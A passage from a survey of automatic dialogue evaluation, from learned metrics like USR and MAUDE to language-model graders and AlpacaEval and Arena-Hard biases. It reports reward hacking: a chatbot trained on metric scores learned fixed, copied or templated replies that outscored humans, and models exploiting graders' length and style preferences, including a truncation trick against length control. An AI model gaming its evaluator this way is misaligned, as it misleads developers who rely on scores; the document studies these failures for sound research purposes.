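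More training with random bad replies hardly helped with bad replies that shared words with the conversation. Sai and colleagues built their own metric, DEB, from BERT, a general language model, and trained it on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges with random bad replies. This raised its accuracy on random replies from 73% to 84%, but on word-sharing replies only from 58% to 60%. Adding word-sharing replies for 100 conversations to its later training raised the share of them that it caught from 46% to 71%.

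This remedy works only for the faults that the developers include. Training RUBER-Large on word-sharing replies alone gave it 90% accuracy on them but lowered its accuracy on random replies from 82% to 64%. MAUDE had shown the same pattern. Even when trained only on random bad replies, DEB had a respectable correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of replies from five real chatbots, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the weakness.

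### A chatbot searches for high scores

Annotators can only write the faults they think of. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used a chatbot to search for faults instead. They trained Facebook's Blenderbot by reinforcement learning. Blenderbot replied to a conversation, a metric scored the reply, and the training program made replies more likely if they scored higher than expected. The researchers examined what the chatbot had learned after 7,500 updates.

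The team did this with six metrics: USR, each of USR's two parts separately, MAUDE, ATT and BLM. ATT is a network trained to tell human replies from machine replies, and BLM scores a reply by the probability Blenderbot's language model assigns it. The team used each metric with three collections of conversations, which gave 18 combinations.

None of the 18 produced a better chatbot. In 13 cases the chatbot ended up giving the same reply whatever the other person had written. In three it copied parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two it inserted words from the conversation into a template, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to [copied phrase]" followed by a promise to let the other person know.

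The table gives average scores on DailyDialog. Deriu and colleagues tested pure copying themselves, without any training, after seeing the chatbot do something similar.

| Metric | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | What the chatbot learned | Pure copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 4.95 | 7.90 | 7.09 (template) | 9.43 |
| USR, real-or-random part | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (copying) | 0.998 |
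| USR, word-prediction part | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed reply) | 0.811 |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed reply) | 0.921 |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed reply) | 0.0002 |
| BLM | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed reply) | 0.233 |

The fixed reply that scored higher than human replies on MAUDE was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" The chatbot gave it in 99% of test conversations, including one about a meeting with somebody's boss. The learned replies scored higher than human ones in 15 of the 18 combinations.

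Mehri and Eskenazi's expectation that generic replies would score about 0.5 also proved wrong. On PersonaChat, a clumsy fixed reply about loving music averaged 0.977 on USR's real-or-random part, against 0.927 for human replies. The expectation was reasonable for "I don't know", which appears throughout the data, but the music reply was a peculiar sentence that no one had ever written, so training had not determined its score.

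ATT's training was meant to prevent this. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes repeatedly training a program to fool the metric and then training the metric on the results. ATT was the only metric that gave copied text a low score throughout. But its highest-scoring replies on DailyDialog and PersonaChat were strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and expletives. On DailyDialog, these scored about 700 times as high as human replies. ATT's scores already correlated poorly with human ratings on those two datasets (0.15 and −0.10), so its failure is less surprising than USR's.

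#### How far the result goes

Deriu and colleagues ran every combination ten times and kept the highest-scoring run, so these results are a worst case. The chatbot's reward was also the metric's score alone, with nothing to keep it close to its original way of talking. Some of the sameness may come from the training method. The researchers suggest that the chatbot stopped exploring once it found a high-scoring strategy, which would explain why it gave one reply instead of many bad ones. Even so, the high score for that reply is a failure of the metrics.

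The three categories are also rough. The team's automatic rules could not classify five of the 18 cases, so people labelled them by hand. In one of these "fixed reply" cases, the most common reply made up only about 1% of the output. The team also did not collect human ratings of the learned replies, which they considered obviously bad. That is safe to assume for gibberish and copied text. It is less clear for BLM on a set of conversations about emotional experiences, where the chatbot learned to say sorry and ask what happened. People might well accept that as an answer to many sad stories, though not to happy ones.

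In another respect, the experiment understates the problem. With the full USR score on DailyDialog, ten runs of reinforcement learning ended with a template scoring 7.09 and missed pure copying, which is simpler and scores 9.43. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a metric is sound. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* reports finding no "magic responses" that always scored highly on its own metric, which is encouraging, but such responses may still exist.

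Once someone has found a strategy of this kind, testing other metrics for it takes little effort. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) built tests from fixed replies, repeated conversation, ungrammatical replies and replies that begin with a speaker's label. They ran these tests on newer metrics, including one that prompts a language model for a score.

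### Why a good correlation did not reveal the weakness

Deriu and colleagues had first checked the metrics against human ratings. On 2,000 ordinary replies from people and a range of chatbots, the full USR score correlated at 0.56 to 0.59 with crowdworkers' ratings, higher than in its original paper. USR was therefore a reasonably good metric for those replies, but it still scored copied text higher than human conversation.

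A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still score absurd replies highly, because a few such replies barely affect the correlation, as the search for the tweets that ADEM scored highest had shown. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.56 on 999 ordinary replies. Adding one terrible reply, two standard deviations above average on the metric and two below average in human ratings, lowers the correlation only to 0.55. If no chatbot in the sample writes such a reply, the correlation doesn't change. But once a developer trains a chatbot on the metric, nearly all of its replies can soon be of that kind.

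Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this into a definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what a developer wants. They call it correlated if it has a positive correlation with the true goal over the behaviour of some starting system. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a worse result on the true goal than the starting system did. In their traffic simulation, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys among ordinary drivers, so speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow. When they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, this relationship broke down and journeys took longer than before.

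The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the starting system never shows. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, if a system may behave in any way at all, raising a proxy can lower the true goal except in trivial cases, such as when one of the two measures is constant. Their theorem doesn't imply that every imperfect metric will fail in practice, since training may never reach the behaviour on which the metric is wrong.

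Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the metric's score a penalty that grows as training moves a chatbot further from the replies on which people checked the metric. They prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal, and that a stronger correlation between the score and that goal allows a smaller penalty. Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a similar penalty, so their models should fail more slowly and less absurdly than the chatbots Deriu and colleagues studied.

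A developer who tries 50 versions of a chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting for the metric's mistakes, though less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended USR for choosing between versions during development but said nobody should use it to claim that one system is better than another. That was sensible advice, since a separate human evaluation can catch a version that won because of an error in the metric.

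A language model prompted to grade replies was not trained for the task by distinguishing real replies from random ones, so there is no reason to expect it to treat a shared phrase as a sign of relevance, as RUBER did. The problem with optimisation can arise however a metric was trained, and the direct way to check for it is to collect new human ratings of the trained model's outputs.

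## From 2023: language models become the graders

Learned metrics such as RUBER and USR had to be trained on real and random replies, and they missed faults that their training didn't cover. In 2023 researchers began grading replies with general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which need only written instructions. The scores from these models matched human ratings more closely than the earlier metrics' scores had. The models could also grade replies on any quality a developer could describe, including helpfulness and safety.

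### Scores, choices and rubrics

Suppose someone asks, "Do you fancy a film tonight?" and a chatbot replies, "Sorry, too tired." A grader can give the reply a score, such as 3 out of 5. It can compare the reply with "Great, I love that idea" and choose the better one. Or it can use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items. If the items are whether the reply answers the invitation, whether it is polite and whether it suggests another evening, this reply passes two of three.

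Choosing between two replies doesn't show whether either is good. A rubric's total depends on which items the developer listed and how much each counts. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that use software tools during a conversation, ranked models both by rubric scores for dialogue quality and by the tasks they completed. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23.

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, combined yes-or-no items with a numerical score. Reworded and slightly shortened, their grading prompt is:

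> Judge the conversation below on four qualities.
> Fluency (0 or 1): is the grammar correct?
> Coherence (0 or 1): do the speakers avoid contradicting themselves? Someone on a first trip to London should not later recall an earlier visit.
> Common sense (0 or 1): is the conversation logical, and does it respect basic facts?
> Overall (1 to 5): how good is it?
> Return only the four numbers, in JSON format.
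> (The conversation follows.)

A program inserts the conversation and reads the four numbers from the output. The original prompt's example of poor common sense is drinking coffee as a summer refreshment. A grader that took this literally could mark down a good conversation about iced coffee.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, found that many open models didn't follow scoring instructions reliably. They asked these models a question, such as whether the reply was relevant, and calculated a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, rather than having the model write one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

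### The early case for model graders

*G-Eval* (2023) was one of the first systematic methods for grading text with a language model. The model first turns the developer's criteria into a list of evaluation steps, then follows those steps to score the text. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) reports that G-Eval with GPT-4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.588 with human ratings on Topical-Chat. USR, which its developers had trained on conversations of that kind, had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on the same collection.

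The best-known evidence came from MT-Bench, also in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Later papers, such as *RouterWorld* (2026), still cite this figure in support of their own graders. Without ties, guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. This makes both GPT-4's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other less impressive, so GPT-4 still roughly matches them.

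Zhang and colleagues tested 30 language models and GPT-4 on existing dialogue datasets. GPT-4's scores for the overall quality of single replies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.68 with human ratings across six datasets. For whole conversations the correlation was 0.74, but that figure comes from a single set of 125 conversations, on which human raters' agreement with one another was between 0.7 and 0.8. GPT-4 did much worse at judging how specific a reply was, with a correlation of 0.34.

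They also damaged good replies and checked whether the scores fell by at least a set margin. They did not test GPT-4 this way. ChatGPT, which had a correlation of 0.54 on single replies, lowered its relevance score enough in only 39% of cases when a random reply replaced the real one, and in 10% when the new reply contradicted the conversation. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 62% and 53%. As with ADEM, a fair correlation on ordinary replies did not guarantee that a grader would detect an obvious fault.

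### Weaker agreement on newer chatbots

Much of this early evidence came from old chatbots. Mendonça and colleagues argued in 2024 that the standard test sets had become too easy, because replies from systems such as Mitsuku were often plainly irrelevant. Three members of their laboratory rated 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They found no fluency problems but judged 12 of the conversations incoherent.

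The best grader's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with the average rating of overall quality. The same grading method had reached 0.71 on the older conversations. With the prompt above, GPT-4 flagged six conversations as incoherent, and only two of them were among the 12. Its accuracy was therefore 86%, slightly worse than the 88% it would have had by passing every conversation. In one conversation it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then says they aren't moving to a different country. The raters gave this conversation 2 out of 5 overall, and GPT-4 gave it 5.

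GPT-4 may have been nearly as good as another person at judging overall quality, even though its correlation of 0.38 is well below the reported agreement of 0.74 among the raters. The higher figure appears to compare each rater with an average that includes the rater's own score. If three equally consistent raters each correlate at 0.74 with their joint average, any two of them correlate at only about 0.33, and a fourth person would correlate with the average at about 0.44. The missed contradictions are stronger evidence against GPT-4 than its correlation with the raters.

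MEDAL extended the comparison to six languages and newer graders. One language model played the user and another the chatbot. Annotators marked eight kinds of fault in 100 conversations per language and rated each conversation overall. GPT-4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the overall ratings, at 0.47, and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest, at 0.30. The annotators also disagreed a good deal with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that also works for graded ratings, ranged from 0.26 for the Chinese annotators to 0.47 for the English ones. Alpha is not a correlation, so comparing it with GPT-4.1's result doesn't show whether the model did better or worse than a person.

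The results for single faults are clearer. The graders recognised conversations without a given fault about as well as people did, but for lapses of empathy, common sense and relevance, even the best graders had an F1 below 0.4, well short of the human annotators. (F1 combines precision with the share of real faults caught.) In one conversation, the user asked for recent data on religious trends and the chatbot asked whether the user had seen any numbers. The annotator noted that the question went unanswered and gave the conversation 3.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 5. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1's labels to choose the conversations, so faults that GPT-4.1 tends to miss are probably underrepresented.

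#### The 2025 dialogue evaluation contest

The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12) produced the weakest results. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 test conversations between students and six chatbots. Each student rated the conversation on up to ten qualities, from empathy to curiosity. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the best graders can do.

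The winner was the organisers' own baseline, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a simple prompt. Its Spearman correlations with human ratings averaged 0.17 across the ten qualities, but the organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged. With the signs included, the average is 0.12. The correlation for overall quality was higher, at 0.38. The prompt defined "skill" and "talent" in almost the same words, yet their correlations were −0.10 and 0.10. With 120 conversations, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.18 either way, so several of the ten figures are indistinguishable from zero. Each conversation had only one human rating, so it is impossible to say how well another person would have matched those ratings.

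All the graders overrated the Mistral chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Mistral did not appear in the earlier conversations that entrants used to develop their graders, although a related model, Mixtral, did.

*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) tested both prompted models and smaller networks trained on human ratings. The trained regression model's average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.42 in validation to 0.15 on the test set, and the prompted graders' fell from 0.22 to 0.15. In validation, the regression model had done best on relevance, repetition, proactivity and curiosity, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.79. On the test set, its correlations for these four ranged from −0.10 to 0.14.

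Inconsistent labels may explain part of this collapse. The scale for those four qualities ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, but most scores were between 6 and 10, which suggests that some raters used a ten-point scale. If so, a network could predict the scores well by recognising which batch a conversation came from, without learning anything about quality. This would not help on a test set with a single scale.

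### JUDGE-BENCH: the result depends on the task

Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. GPT-4o, the best overall, averaged a kappa of 0.28 on category labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ratings. The results behind these averages vary widely. The last column below gives the agreement between a single rater and the combined human judgment, which is slightly inflated because the combined judgment includes that rater's own.

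| Material judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Lines of everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot replies (PersonaChat) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

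GPT-4o matched a human rater on recipes and factual consistency, but not on chatbot replies. On safety, it agreed with people less often than chance would predict, which gave it a negative kappa. Some models refused to label sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random label. Random labels tend to move kappa towards zero but not below it, so refusals alone can't explain the negative score.

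The low figure for Topical-Chat also depends on how GPT-4o was used. Vasselli and colleagues used a 2024 version of the same model on what appear to be the same ratings. They averaged its scores for several qualities with a score for overall quality, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.62 with the human overall ratings. (Kendall's statistic compares rankings pair by pair and usually gives lower values than Spearman's.) For single qualities such as relevance and naturalness, the correlation was still about 0.55. The prompt and how scores are combined can evidently make a large difference, though Bavaresco and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and none helped consistently. A developer can't assume that a published agreement figure will hold for a different prompt, even with the same model and data.

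### Graders and people in 2026

Agreement between people is the natural standard for a grader, but the usual comparison favours the grader. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, and a grader is exactly as good as one more person. Researchers usually compare the grader with the average of several people's ratings. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so with three people the grader's correlation with the average will be about 0.61. The grader will seem better than a person because 0.61 is higher than the 0.5 correlation between two people.

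He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. They applied the method to three software tasks, such as rating summaries of code. Over all items, the best grader from each of the original studies agreed with people less than a held-out person did. On disputed commit messages (notes describing a code change), GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well the message explained the reason for the change, but the fairer comparison reduced that advantage.

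Studies of conversation from the same year mostly use the simpler comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) covers 37 conversations, *MSI-Bench* (2026) and *MP-Bench* (2026) test voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, and *Ask or Answer* (2026) is about correcting health misinformation. RouterWorld's questions mostly have a single correct answer. All the figures in the table are corrected for chance, though the formulas differ.

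| Study | What the grader judged | Grader and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RouterWorld* | Correctness of answers | 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| *ToolTurns* | Task success | 0.68 | not reported |
| *ToolTurns* | Dialogue quality | 0.53 | not reported |
| *In-Car Conversational Assistants* | Conversation quality | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| *MP-Bench* | Appropriate behaviour in a group | 0.65 | 0.75 |
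| *MSI-Bench* | Pass-or-fail rubric items | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| *Ask or Answer* | Quality of health dialogues | 0.55 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

These graders are far better than chance and sometimes about as consistent with people as people are with one another. The two results that exceed human agreement warrant some caution. The in-car figure comes from GPT-5, one of the two best of six candidates. The other four had kappas between 0.57 and 0.60, and a gap of 0.03 on 37 conversations means little. In MSI-Bench, the annotators saw the grader's evidence before labelling, which may have biased them towards its verdicts. Developers who want to use a grader also have more reason to publish a successful validation than a failed one.

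A high correlation can also come partly from differences between systems. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports Spearman correlations with human raters of at least 0.84 for Gemma 4, an open model, and 0.73 to 0.77 for a second open grader from the Qwen family. The 100 samples came from five speech models, so some of Gemma's agreement with the raters could come from distinguishing good speech models from bad ones.

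### Six predictions from the dialogue record

The following predictions are inferences from the history of dialogue metrics, not findings of the underlying studies. Each is based on a cause of the metrics' failure that could still affect model grading, and each could be wrong.

#### 1. Agreement falls on systems absent from validation

ADEM's scores matched human ratings much less closely on replies from a chatbot left out of its training. A grader's mistakes depend partly on how a system writes, so a validation set reveals only the mistakes the grader makes on systems like those in the set. Agreement with human ratings should drop most on new systems for graders trained on such ratings, because they can learn patterns specific to one dataset.

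In an early example, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human toxicity ratings of online shop chatbots (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*). The tuned model's agreement with human ratings (alpha) was 0.75 on new replies from the same dataset and 0.41 on a different toxicity dataset, though tuning had improved agreement there too. The prediction would be wrong if graders agreed with people equally well on familiar and unfamiliar systems whose replies varied equally in quality.

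#### 2. Surface features move scores

Surface features such as length, formatting and tone can change while the substance of a reply stays the same. ADEM learned from its raters to favour short replies, and RUBER treated shared words as a sign of relevance. Language models also learn from text and human preferences in which such features often accompany quality, so a grader can score replies by these features instead of their substance. A modern grader's bias may differ from ADEM's, and it could well prefer long replies. A fair test compares two versions of a reply that differ only in the feature and that careful human readers rate the same. If graders also give both versions the same average score across many such pairs, the prediction that surface features affect their scores is wrong.

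#### 3. Selecting or training on the score makes it a worse measure

Suppose a grader's scores correlate at 0.7 with true quality across 50 versions of a chatbot. On average, the highest-scoring version will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean score but only about 1.6 above the mean quality. The difference is grader error that happens to favour that version. Training a chatbot to raise its score can do more damage than selecting among versions, because it can produce replies unlike any in the validation set. One chatbot trained this way learned to answer everything with a question about a car.

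To test this prediction, researchers need new human ratings of the outputs after selection or training. The prediction fails if the grader's scores still match human ratings as closely as before and quality has risen as much as the scores.

#### 4. High agreement over a few widely spaced systems says little about close ones

ADEM's correlation of 0.95 was measured across four sources that were easy to tell apart. Suppose a grader has the same correlation across a varied group of models, and a developer then uses it on models whose quality is spread only a quarter as widely. If the grader's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.61.

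However, the errors might shrink, because two versions of one model often write similarly, so a grader's bias may help both equally and cancel out. BLEU, likewise, worked best when it compared variants of one translation system. If graders order neighbouring versions of a model as reliably as they order very different models, this prediction is wrong.

#### 5. Agreement is better where few answers are acceptable

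BLEU worked poorly on conversation because one reference could not represent the many acceptable replies. A grader that doesn't use a reference avoids this problem. But people still disagree more when many answers are acceptable, so the grader has a less definite target.

The 2026 figures fit the prediction so far. Agreement between graders and people was highest on RouterWorld's factual answers, and in ToolTurns it was higher for task success than for dialogue quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and the grader did better on replies where more of them agreed. Even where all five agreed, the grader's agreement with them was 0.93 on yes-or-no labels and 0.63 on a graded scale, though a finer scale also leaves more room for disagreement. The prediction would fail if agreement proved equally high on open-ended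 requests. A grader that does worse on open-ended requests isn't necessarily worse than a person, because people also agree less with each other on those requests.

#### 6. Scores bunch and separate good from better poorly

This prediction is the least certain of the six. ADEM's scores clustered together partly because its training penalised large errors heavily, and a prompted grader isn't trained that way. But a grader that must choose a whole number from 1 to 5 will still give many replies the same score, especially when most of them are good.

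Vasselli and colleagues saw the effect when they added a label such as "user:" to the start of good replies. When GPT-4o gave whole-number scores, the original reply did not score higher than the labeled one in 27% of the DailyDialog cases, mostly because of ties. Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities cut this to 3%. Scores can also bunch because of the instructions. Given a short rubric, Janusko and colleagues' two Qwen graders mostly gave 1s and 2s for toxicity, where 1 meant severe toxicity, while people mostly gave 4s and 5s. Giving the larger grader the full guidelines written for human annotators raised its alpha from −0.40 to 0.76. The prediction would be wrong if graders ranked replies that people consider good as reliably as another person would.

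### Old failures that should not return

A language model can grade a reply without a reference, so its scores should no longer depend on a single reference reply. A developer can reintroduce that dependence by telling the grader to compare each answer with one reference reply.

Capable graders should also rarely show near-zero agreement with human judgements on ordinary text, because they can recognise paraphrases, irrelevance and broken grammar. ADEM scored replies with reversed words above the originals about half the time. In Vasselli and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored replies with scrambled, missing or repeated words as high as the originals in at most 5% of cases. Repeating the previous message fooled UniEval, a smaller metric trained for the task, in 76% of the DailyDialog cases, but GPT-4o resisted this trick. Agreement can still be near zero on particular labels. In JUDGE-BENCH,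 GPT-4o had an average kappa of only 0.05 on two category labels for Topical-Chat replies.

### Were the older networks too weak to compare?

The obvious objection to all six predictions is that ADEM-era networks were too weak for their failures to predict those of GPT-4 and its successors. ADEM compressed each text to 50 numbers and learned to rate from fewer than 3,000 examples. A network like that may have relied on length because it could not capture what the reply meant. If so, more capable models should not have the same failures.

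Good evidence supports this. With every prompt tested, GPT-4 agreed more closely than GPT-3.5 with the raters of GPT-3.5's conversations. Of the six graders in the in-car study, only GPT-5 and its smaller version matched human agreement. The objection answers the worry about nonsense and weakens the predictions about surface features and bunched scores, since a grader that understands a reply has less need for shortcuts.

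A grader's greater understanding does much less to weaken the predictions about selection and closely matched systems. Those predictions follow from measurement error, which a more accurate grader reduces but does not eliminate. A stronger chatbot may also be better at finding the errors its grader still makes. Greater understanding also doesn't help when the human ratings reward the wrong thing, as they did when crowdworkers preferred short, generic replies.

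More capable models don't always agree more closely with people, either. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on their software tasks and found no consistent gain over the older graders, which included GPT-4 and Mistral Large. The older graders had scored below the human baseline, so there was room to improve. The models rated code and commit messages, so the result may not carry over to conversation. It is still a reason to test each new grader instead of assuming that a stronger model no longer has the old problems.

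## Helpfulness: length, style and self-preference

Public rankings of helpfulness have relied on model graders since 2023, so they provide an early test of several of the six predictions. In AlpacaEval, one of the best known, a model could rise in the rankings just by writing longer answers.

### How AlpacaEval ranked models

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions resembling those that people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. In the procedure that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer every instruction. A grader built on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions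 would give a win rate of 50%.

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. They did not correct for length because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to make answers longer than people would want. Dubois and colleagues measured how much this could raise the win rate by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for either a concise answer or as much detail as possible. Each cell shows the win rate before and after the length correction described below.

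| Model | Concise | No request | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

Claude 2.1 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when the prompt made no request about length. Adding one sentence to the prompt put Claude 2.1 almost nine points ahead. Some of the change may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful, but a ranking of models shouldn't depend this much on the prompt.

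### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length. Dubois and colleagues fitted this equation to the grader's past verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term represents the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and the last represents how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect, fitted separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer four standard deviations longer than the baseline's gains little more than an answer two standard deviations longer.

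Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which brings the total to 0.21 and the probability of winning to 55%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the total to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this adjusted probability over all 805 instructions.

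The correction changed the order of well-known models. Before it, a Mistral model tuned by Snorkel led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After it, the Snorkel model trailed by 30.0% to 40.4%. The models that lost the most were open models trained on preference data, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that such models had been exploiting the grader's preference for length.

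The method also has weaknesses. If a model writes its longest answers on the subjects it knows best, the equation may attribute some of that knowledge to length. The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only the strongest intact. The resulting system had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% and a corrected one of 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

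### What a correlation of 0.98 allows

Across 38 models, the original win rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Length control raised it to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but no dialogue metric reliably matched human rankings as closely as this model grader did.

A developer choosing between two similar models needs to know something else, and the 0.98 hardly helps. Spearman's formula is

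ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Imagine a benchmark that sorts the 38 models into the right groups of four, from best to worst, but has the order backwards inside every group, with the two left over also swapped. Each group of four adds 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 to the sum, and the last pair adds 2, for a total of 182. The correlation is 0.98, yet the benchmark would be wrong about any two models in the same group.

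Length still affects length-controlled win rates enough to reorder models with similar scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the target length for one tuned Llama 3 model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That six-point difference is roughly the gap between Mistral Medium and Claude 3 Sonnet on the length-controlled leaderboard.

Some direct evidence on models of similar quality comes from Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a model grader compares answers with a baseline's. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena across eight leading models. The fourth prediction implies a lower correlation among strong models. But eight systems are only a little more informative than ADEM's four, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about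 0.25 to 0.96.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard because internet users may vote for surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as accuracy. The grader may have the same weakness, just as ADEM favored generic replies like its raters did.

### Style against substance

Feuer and colleagues examined Arena-Hard after a tuned version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on it. They describe the tuned model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. They asked four graders for verdicts on five separate qualities as well as an overall verdict, then compared the resulting scores across models. Averaged over the graders, the style score had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for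 conciseness.

The same grader produced all the scores, so it may have picked a winner first and then rated its style higher. The scores therefore don't establish that style decided the verdicts.

Their second experiment is more convincing because they altered the tuned Llama model's answers directly. They changed each answer in one way and graded it again with GPT-4o mini.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
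|---|---|
| Repetitive, monotonous wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm runs through a whole answer, while the false fact may occupy one sentence. Feuer and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the altered answers, and people might well have marked down the sarcasm too. The penalty for shortening answers is harder to defend. It was nearly five times the penalty for a serious error, even though the program that shortened them had instructions to keep every factual claim. A grader this sensitive to tone could cause more trouble in safety grading, where a harmful answer can be polite.

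Among the eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. Human votes correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.65 and 0.68. So part of the gap between Arena-Hard and tests of correctness comes from human preferences, which the grader imitates, and part may come from the grader itself.

### The same content in two formats

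Testing the second prediction requires pairs of answers that differ only in a surface feature. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) built such pairs to test five graders. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content as plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without adding facts. An unbiased grader would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the grader always chose the markdown or longer answer.

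| Grader | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

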